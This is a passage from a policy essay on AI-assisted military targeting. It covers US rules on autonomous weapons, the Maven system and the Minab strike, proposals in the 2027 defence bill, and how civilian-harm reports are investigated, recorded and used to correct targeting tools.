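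Even if officials treated Maven and the missile as one system, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person approves the target. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. That review, the main safeguard for autonomous weapons, would therefore not apply to software that proposes hundreds of targets a day.

A 2025 Congressional Research Service report, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, likewise describes the directive as focused on how operators select and engage targets with autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the most influential software under review, but it could also lead to arguments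 over whether a map or a translation tool is a weapon. A simpler solution would be a separate category for software that influences decisions to use force, with its own rules on testing and records.

### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited lessons from Iran, but his examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space, neither of which involves software that recommends targets for people to approve.

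On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review of the policy every year after that. The new version must provide for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". No announcement or press report of a new directive had appeared by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest one known to the public. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, and the Pentagon may have made changes that it has not disclosed.

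The memorandum's "Accountability" section forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting Americans' civil liberties. It doesn't mention civilians near a target. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires testing and lists precise operations that minimise harm to civilians as one of AI's benefits, but it sets no rule for checking whether that benefit occurs.

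NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a 2024 framework for using AI to estimate civilian casualties or detect noncombatants before a lethal strike. It required rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimates. The framework was one of the few US rules written for the tasks that matter most to civilians near a target. The White House ordered a new governance policy within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. Anyone responsible for civilian protection should check whether either restores the 2024 requirements.

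### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that fast wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

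When asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the chapter's can both be true, because the official described the present and the chapter concerns the future. The official did not explain which decisions are "critical". Adding a site to a target list might not qualify, even though every later reviewer starts from that entry.

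The doctrine also tells forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any.

These warnings would be easier to enforce if they came with a minimum review time or a required second source. One passage could encourage over-reliance because it suggests that AI may corroborate target data by quickly comparing them across several platforms. If the platforms had all copied the label "naval facility" from the same database, their agreement would not corroborate the label, and a commander who treated it as confirmation would have little excuse.

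Moving from approving each strike to monitoring a system would also change what a commander has to know. A person who approves each strike can consider the evidence for that target, while a person who monitors a system has to judge in advance what it will attack, where and for how long. The commander who switches it on would still be deciding on an attack under Article 57, but with less information about who might be at the place it hits.

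### What Palantir answers for

Palantir responded to the Minab strike by saying that it does not own the data in Maven and that finding flaws in the intelligence is not its job. The company has a strong case on the first point. Its engineers did not label the school, and many of them could not lawfully open the classified record. If a supplier had to answer for every entry, the agencies that write the records would have less reason to keep them current.

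The argument is weaker for functions that the company sells. Palantir has advertised alerts about ageing intelligence, and since the strike it has built tools that look for reasons to disqualify a target. It should answer for whether those tools work as it told the military they would. Palantir is at fault if a programming error keeps an alert from appearing, but the commander is at fault for dismissing an alert that does appear.

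American courts make it very hard for victims to establish who is responsible for a strike. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that the government was immune from suits over wartime combat activities and that the manufacturers owed no duty of care to people against whom the military directs force.

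Contractors have another defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. It can protect them from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is uncertain how this applies to a commercial language model not built to a military specification. Requiring the same disclosure is still sensible in any contract, so that a supplier that knows its model undercounts people in drone images has to tell the buyer.

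### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic, whose model Claude was then in use on classified networks, refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against a leading US technology firm unprecedented.

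Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company insisted that people should make the final decision to use force. Neither limit would have ruled out using Claude to recommend targets. Maven used it this way while people approved the strikes, so a strike like the one in Minab would have been within the company's terms.

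NSPM-11 later made the government's position a general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year.

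The government's best argument is that it, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses a model. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither the public nor the troops choose a company's executives. Commanders also can't properly answer for an operation if a supplier can switch off their software halfway through. If each company set its own terms, what staff were allowed to do might depend on which model they used.

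One argument for company limits is that developers have seen how their models fail and may know that a use is unsafe before any commander does. "Any lawful use" also offers little protection where the law has not caught up with the technology. A company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong, as Google did when it left Project Maven in 2018, and the government can then buy from someone else.

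The two sides' arguments apply to different kinds of limit. A company should be free to state before a sale that its model is unsuitable for a task, and to decline the contract if the buyer disagrees. That leaves the commander better informed and fully responsible. A company's power to disable its model during an operation is much harder to defend, because a sudden failure could endanger civilians if staff were using the model to look for them. Lasting rules on human control belong in legislation, which would bind every supplier and would still apply when the Pentagon changed models.

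According to a commentary in Just Security, military investment and attention go mainly to lethality, speed and scale, while AI that could strengthen civilian protection is underfunded. Suppliers can forbid certain uses by contract, but those limits don't fund work on protecting civilians, such as better tools for identifying schools.

### The proposals in the 2027 defence bill

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, ahead of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. The bill would require training and design features that help commanders understand what a system is doing, and would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. It would also write into law an office within the Pentagon's policy staff for reducing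 civilian harm.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included large parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the defence act, along with a proposal by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Just Security compares the main texts:

| Proposal | Who would answer | What the military would record |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | A clear human chain of command, with commanders and operators able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | The data and logic behind target selection, plus system failures and near misses |
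| House defence bill | The Pentagon would write rules on human responsibility | The Pentagon would write rules on audits and traceability, and set up reporting of AI incidents |
| Kelly | Commanders and operators who understand the system and its context | Targeting decisions |
| Schiff | A designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Incidents and system failures |
| Gillibrand | A person who reviews uncertain or unusual outputs | Documents and audit trails for the riskiest uses |

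A separate bill by Elissa Slotkin would impose three bans, including one on lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive that ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system made no more errors than trained people. The Senate defence bill keeps the bans but drops the waiver.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly's amendment would effectively override NSPM-11 by preventing people from being removed from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Senate bill's wording is weaker. It defines ultimate human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the system's use of force. A human on the loop can do all of that without approving each attack.

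The House bill is less detailed but deals more directly with the gap in Directive 3000.09. Its section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which closely describes Maven. The Senate's section 1647 also covers military AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of how an AI tool affects civilians, and most of the reporting rules concern technical failures. If staff relied too much on a tool that worked as intended, the incident might never enter the database.

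The bill has moved slowly. The Senate committee approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against the whole bill partly because of its cost. On 14 July, a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed 50-46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version on 22 July, nearly along party lines. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war in Iran, so the votes are weak evidence of how much support the AI rules have.

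By early December, negotiators were finishing a joint text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders expected to release it within days, and that Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century. Her report is about chip export restrictions and does not mention the rules on military AI. None of those rules had become law, and it was not publicly known whether section 1524 or section 1647 had survived the negotiations.

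If the proposals fail, they may return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed, whose proposal was the basis for the Senate text, as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027.

### The Red Cross, the United Nations and Britain

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those designed to attack people. It wants limits on other autonomous weapons, such as where and for how long they may operate. It accepts that decision support can help people follow the law, as long as they still make the legal judgments themselves.

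UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. In October 2023, he and the ICRC's president urged states to agree on a treaty by 2026, a goal the Geneva talks have missed. The UN has only general principles for AI that supports human decisions. The General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and states discussed the subject further in June 2026. Before that meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warned that civilian protection would gradually weaken if states accepted statistical outputs in place of legal assessment.

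Britain also opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". But its 2022 policy on defence AI covers more than weapons, and requires the armed forces to establish clearly who is responsible for an AI system's results and how people control it throughout its life. A 2024 directive, *Dependable AI in Defence*, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. As written, these rules cover targeting software better than Directive 3000.09 does, because they apply whether or not the software is classed as a weapon, but they don't guarantee that the person responsible for a particular strike had time to check it.

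Israel has answered criticism of its conduct in Gaza by saying that its analysts make the final decisions, which is close to the Pentagon's statement about humans in the loop. The Red Cross standard is harder to meet, because a person can approve a recommendation without making the legal judgment behind it.

### The records that make a decision auditable

Whatever rules apply, investigators can't establish who knew what unless somebody saved it at the time. For each target, a force needs at least six kinds of record:

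| Record | What to save | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version, settings and the instructions staff gave it | Whether anyone had tested this model for this task |
| Inputs | The images, reports and database entries, with their dates | Whether signs of civilians were available |
| Output | The exact answer, including warnings and low-ranked results | Whether the model missed civilians or staff ignored a warning |
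| Reviewer | Name, role and training | Who had a duty to check, and whether they were able to |
| Time spent | When the reviewer opened the file and its sources, and when they decided | Whether a real check was possible |
| Reasons | The latest evidence of military use, and why the reviewer dismissed any warning | What the reviewer and commander believed, and on what basis |

The force should also keep the brief exactly as the commander saw it. If an analyst's doubt appears in the file but not in the brief, the commander may have a good excuse, and whoever wrote or checked the brief should have to explain the omission.

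Saving the original output matters because an LLM can produce a different answer to the same question the next day. Investigators may also be unable to query the model again if the supplier has retired it or the military has removed it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. One campaign may also involve several models. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief stated in a sworn court declaration in June 2026 that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Without a record for each target, nobody can tell which of those strikes involved Grok or how it was used.

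The Pentagon already requires part of this in software development. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, teams that develop software with AI must record the models, versions and significant data sets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve changes that affect safety. The developers remain accountable for the result. It would be odd to require less for target nominations.

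The files would be easy to store. If each took up 500 megabytes, the files for the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign would need 6.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Staff time is a bigger constraint, so software should automatically save everything except the reasons. In an urgent strike, the reviewer could record the reasons aloud and complete the entry afterwards, and the file would keep both versions.

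Some of these records can mislead. A file may stay open for 30 minutes while the reviewer works on something else, so a log of which images they enlarged is better evidence of review than the total time. People who fear punishment may write down reasons meant to protect themselves. Supervisors can reduce this by treating a recorded doubt as good work, even when it delays a strike that turns out to have been lawful.

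The unit that carried out the strike should not be able to change or delete the files. A second copy, held by an office outside the unit's chain of command, would let investigators check for alterations. The force should also keep files on refused strikes, because they show whether reviewers ever say no and what evidence persuaded them to.

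## Investigating harm after a strike and correcting the process

Records saved before a strike show what staff knew but seldom show who died. To find that out, investigators need reports from people who were there and enough staff to check them. The Pentagon began building an organisation for this work in 2022 and cut most of it in 2025, the year before the war in Iran. Language models could help the remaining staff review reports faster, but the AI assistant the Pentagon has developed for civilian protection does a different job.

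### From a report to an answer

The first report of civilian harm may come from the crew's own video, a journalist, an aid group or a victim's family. US law requires the Pentagon to provide a public channel for submitting these reports. When Airwars tried to send documentation of civilian casualties to Southern Command, the US headquarters for Latin America, the command replied that it had no infrastructure for such reports, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

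*Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a 2025 study by Morais Figueiredo and Lewis for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), outlines how New Zealand's armed forces handle a report of civilian harm. Staff who learn of an incident notify their superiors, make an initial assessment and write an incident report. Investigators then establish what happened and share their findings, and the military considers what amends to offer. Finally, a designated authority closes the case, so it is clear who is responsible if a report is rejected.

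In the United States, staff in the regional commands' Civilian Harm Assessment Cells do most of the investigating after a strike. Guidance from the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence tells them to decide whether it is "more likely than not" that a US operation harmed civilians. If they decide it did, the military can acknowledge the harm, make condolence payments, provide medical care or repair buildings. US policy is to choose the response together with the people affected, but Morais Figueiredo and Lewis write that militaries have rarely responded to harm effectively and consistently.

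### Matching a report to a strike

Suppose a woman reports that a bomb hit her brother's house in Iran on Tuesday night and killed six people. Staff work out where the house is and search the strike log for attacks near that place and time. US forces usually log strikes in universal time, which is three and a half hours behind Iran. If the bomb fell at 1:30 a.m. on Wednesday, which many people would still call Tuesday night, the log shows 10 p.m. on Tuesday. Staff who search only up to midnight on Tuesday in Iran will stop at 8:30 p.m. in the log and miss the strike.

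If staff find no strike in the log that matches a family's report, the report may be false, another country's aircraft may have dropped the bomb, or the log may be incomplete. Staff should therefore widen the search by a day and a few kilometres before they reject the report. If they find several possible strikes, they can compare the drone video with the family's photographs.

The target record can also mislead assessors. If it lists a school as a naval facility, the error that led to the strike may also lead an assessor to assume that the dead were sailors and overlook the civilian deaths. Assessors can avoid this by using outside evidence to identify the dead before they open the target record.

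### Why military and outside counts differ

Airwars counted several times as many civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria as the US-led coalition did, partly because the two use different evidence. Airwars' researchers monitor local-language news and social media, collect photographs and witness accounts, and publish what they find. Military assessors have strike logs and classified video but seldom speak to survivors. At a workshop in November 2024, Central Command presented its first interview with a harmed person under the Pentagon's new civilian-protection programme.

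Airwars and the US military also treat uncertain cases differently. Airwars puts each incident into one of six categories: confirmed, fair, weak, contested, discounted, or no civilian harm reported. The US military accepts or rejects each report based on whether it is "more likely than not" true, which can distort the total. Suppose a force receives 100 reports, each of one death and each with a 40% chance of being true. It would reject all 100, although about 40 of the deaths probably happened. If each report had a 60% chance of being true, it would accept all 100, and its total would be about 40 too high. Publishing the unsettled cases separately would let readers see how much the total depends on them.

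After a coalition airstrike, it can take years to learn which country dropped the bomb. The Dutch public did not find out until 2019 that their country was responsible for a 2015 airstrike in Iraq that killed at least 70 civilians, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. Politics can also affect official counts. In Britain, an elected minister can reject an allegation of civilian harm before it is published, according to Airwars.

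The higher count is not always right. *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (Finkelstein and Kittrie, 2025) describes how, in 2017, Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review of the campaign against ISIS. The review found that the reported tolls were inaccurate, but that the true toll was higher than the United States had recognised.

### The Action Plan and the Center

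Mattis's review led to a department-wide policy on civilian harm, and in August 2022 the Biden administration published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It set 11 objectives and divided them into 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania, the plan created the assessment cells and specialist officers, along with Civilian Environment Teams to study how people live in an area of operations. CIVIC (2024) reported that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions by late 2024.

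The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was meant to connect this work. It opened in April 2023 with five military staff and grew to about 40 people, who trained others, advised commands and studied past harm. The center's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025) gives an example of how its findings could change the process. In 2024, the center's staff joined the working group on collateral damage estimation and helped identify gaps in the method, including in how it treated secondary explosions and people passing through the target area.

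### The cuts and the abandoned database

Senior officers advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the programme, according to Rose and Allam (2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). By the end of September 2025, the Center had nine people left, seven civilians and two service members. Officials told Turse (2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*) that it still had nine in July 2026 and that its staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. Central Command's own civilian-protection team shrank from ten people to one, according to Truthout.

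The Army also stopped funding a database that would have held reports of civilian harm from every command in a standard format. The Center had been working out how to compare such reports with operational records. In May 2026, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the database could have been used to do so.

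That would have depended on the Army getting the database to work. It was due to enter use in October 2025, but testers had found it unusable, with serious problems in how it managed data. The Center has since had to look for a substitute among the Pentagon's existing software. A working database would have let staff find earlier reports about the same place, though it could not have confirmed a death by itself.

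### The inspector general's findings and the Pentagon's reply

The Department of War Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined progress on the Action Plan between October 2024 and September 2025 and published its findings in May 2026. The department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025, or six according to the review's appendix. It had fully met none of them by the September 2025 deadline.

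Some problems began before the cuts. Many parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not establish who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff also never gave the assessment cells minimum standards, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to check. Without such standards, two commands could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

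In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed closing or shrinking the Center. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it to have one. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security argues that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law.

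Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that the department was obeying the law, had named a senior official for civilian casualty policy, and still had full-time staff at the Center. He saw no need for a compliance plan and said the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the department considers civilian protection in all phases of planning and "remains committed" to its responsibilities.

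Colby's argument addresses only part of the law. The inspector general pointed out in response that the senior official also has to oversee a policy with uniform standards for recording harm and investigating allegations. The law gives the Center nine purposes, and the abandoned database was designed to serve three of them.

Outsiders have questioned the inspector general's independence because the administration dismissed the previous one and the successor had earlier ties to the administration. If that influenced the review, it probably made the findings milder. Wes Bryant, who used to run the Center's assessments of civilian harm, called the review a "whitewash".

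There is also a case for changing the programme without abolishing it. Finkelstein and Kittrie acknowledge that its guidance could restrict troops too much if they misunderstood it. They want it to concentrate on accurate targeting, new technology, enemies who use human shields, and work with allies. They argue that hitting the wrong target wastes weapons as well as lives, and military officials told the inspector general much the same. Rose and Allam reported in August that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme. Colby expected to finish reviewing the policy by the end of 2026.

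### The Center's AI assistant

The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes the assistant as a prototype. It runs on AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and draws on the Center's guidance and research. Staff use it during operations to analyse information about the civilian environment, such as where people live and which services they rely on. The Center and an unnamed company also tried connecting the assistant to Maven, and civil affairs staff used this connection in the Army exercise Scarlet Dragon. The 97% time saving mentioned earlier comes from that exercise.

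The published description of the assistant concerns understanding an area during an operation, which could help prevent harm. It does not mention using the assistant to investigate reports afterwards or to decide whether a strike killed civilians, although headlines about "AI assessments" can give the impression that the assistant makes that decision.

In its account of the assistant, the department does not name the underlying language model, say who checks the answers, give an error rate, or explain what "validating" involved. If staff used to call a local official to confirm that a clinic was open, and the assistant instead found the clinic in a second database, the work would be faster but the evidence weaker. Three Army corps have asked for improved versions, so some users evidently find the assistant helpful, but that does not show its answers are right.

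### What a language model could do with reports of harm

An LLM could translate incoming reports, group those that seem to describe the same incident, and suggest strikes that match. When a report gives an imprecise time, such as "Tuesday night", it could search several time windows at once. It could also draft a timeline from the strike log, hospital statements and witness accounts, with a link from each entry to its source. An investigator could check the entries against their sources and concentrate on the gaps in the timeline.

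The main danger is that the model will bury a true report. Suppose a command receives 1,000 reports, of which 300 describe real harm from its strikes. A model marks reports for investigation but misses 10% of the real cases and wrongly marks 20% of the others:

| | Real harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked for investigation | 270 | 140 | 410 |
| Set aside | 30 | 560 | 590 |

The 140 unnecessary investigations take time, but investigators can correct those mistakes. The other 30 mistakes are real cases among the reports that the model set aside, and nobody will correct them unless someone reads those reports. A person who read 60 of the reports, chosen at random, would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one real case, which would be a reason to read the rest.

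Reports can also be lost later in the process. The model may merge reports of two bombed houses on one street, and the second family is never counted. It may find no matching strike because it put the house in the wrong village. Its summary may leave out the one detail that identifies the dead as civilians. Human Rights Watch warns that false or misleading output from military AI is often hard to detect.

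Bias is a particular concern when a force investigates itself. Two of the conflict-monitoring models described earlier treated violence by state forces as legitimate more often than the same acts by other armed groups. A model with this bias might too often classify the people hit by a strike as fighters.

A simple safeguard is to let the model move a report up the queue but never close it. A named person should sign every rejection after reading the original report, and the sender should get the reasons and a chance to add evidence.

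### Whether AI can make up for the lost staff

A defence official claimed that Maven offers civilians a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The best argument for using AI here is scale. Christopher Maier, then the Pentagon's senior civilian for special operations, warned before the cuts that a large war could involve thousands of strikes in an hour, too many to assess by traditional methods alone, according to the trade site SOFX. A study commissioned by the Center similarly suggested that staff in a large war might have to assess harm across whole areas instead of incident by incident, and recommended AI for analysing the data.

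Published accounts do not show that the Pentagon cut the Center's jobs because the assistant could do them, although The New Republic's headline implies that it replaced the staff with AI. The Center was already studying AI in 2024, when it was still growing, and its specialists developed the assistant to help people like themselves.

Even the 97% saving would not make up for the cuts. Central Command's team lost 90% of its people, so the one who remains could do the same work only if the tasks that take 97% less time had filled about 93% of the team's hours. But much of the lost work is of other kinds, such as interviewing survivors, judging which local groups are reliable, training staff and persuading a commander to change a tactic. During the 2025 bombing of Yemen, the Center advised Central Command on how far to trust local organisations' reports of harm. A model could summarise those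 organisations' past reports, but people have to build the relationships needed to get new ones.

AI also needs data. An article in Just Security argues that records of civilian harm are fragmented and under-resourced, and that without good data on civilians, military AI will reinforce existing blind spots. The cuts that reduced the staff also ended the project meant to organise those records.

Faster targeting may also increase the work, because a force that uses AI to attack more sites will have more strikes to investigate. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, calls for better documentation and analysis of harm. Its foreword warns that AI can generate targets faster than people can validate them. On the public evidence, AI could help a fully staffed team handle more reports, but nobody has shown that it can replace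 most of the team.

### Using the findings

An investigation protects other civilians only if it leads to changes. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis recommend that militaries first build a shared picture of where civilians are and set up a system to track harm. Militaries should then use the data to revise commanders' guidance and plans, tactics, training and equipment, and check periodically whether the changes are working. For each incident, the system should record the weapon, the type of target, the circumstances of the attack, the place, and the harm that staff had predicted.

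In Ukraine, a tracking group that the armed forces set up in 2018 used such records to find that certain mortars caused a disproportionate number of civilian casualties. This was partly because officers could approve their use at a lower rank than other artillery required, so the armed forces raised the level of approval. In Afghanistan, a NATO tracking cell had enough data by 2009 to identify trends, and civilian harm gradually fell as commanders changed their tactics. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis attribute this partly to the data, though other things about the war were also changing.

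With foundation models in the process, investigators also need the saved output and the reviewer's reasons to find out where a mistake began. Each kind of mistake calls for a different correction, and a search for other cases:

| What investigators find | What to correct | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| The target record gave the wrong use | The record and the no-strike list | Other records of the same age or from the same source |
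| More people were inside than predicted | The occupancy figures, once enough similar cases confirm the error | Pending strikes that rely on those figures |
| The model missed people who were visible | The test set, by adding similar cases | Sites that the same model cleared in similar conditions |
| A reviewer dismissed a correct warning | The time allowed, or the evidence needed to dismiss a warning | Other warnings dismissed in the same period |

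The last column is the most urgent during a campaign. If one school was listed as a barracks, correcting that record will not protect the pupils of another school whose record has the same error. Somebody has to be responsible for each correction and have a deadline for it, and should tell the investigators when it is done.

### Suspending a tool after grave harm

Investigations can take months, and staff may go on using the same tool on similar targets in the meantime. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), proposes that Congress require a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review, and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike whenever there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Hudson compares the suspension to a practice in software engineering, where a team whose service fails too often stops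 releasing new versions until it has fixed the cause. The Red Cross has also recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legality. The House's 2027 defence bill contains no automatic suspension.

An enemy could abuse such a rule by inventing a massacre to get a useful system switched off. Staff also rely on Maven for so much of their work that suspending all of Maven in the middle of a battle could leave them knowing less about nearby civilians.

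A narrower rule would reduce both risks. An office outside the unit's chain of command could have, for example, three days to check whether a strike matches the report and whether civilians probably died. If both are true, it would suspend only the function that may have failed, and only in the conditions where that may have happened. After a strike like the one in Minab, staff might have to stop using the software to nominate fixed buildings from old records, but could still use it to search for schools. They could resume the suspended use once the tool and its reviewers had passed a new test on similar cases, or investigators had shown that the tool was not involved.

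The suspension should not depend on proof that the tool caused the harm. Nine months after the Minab strike, the public evidence still does not establish what part Maven played, so a rule requiring that proof might not yet have led to a suspension.
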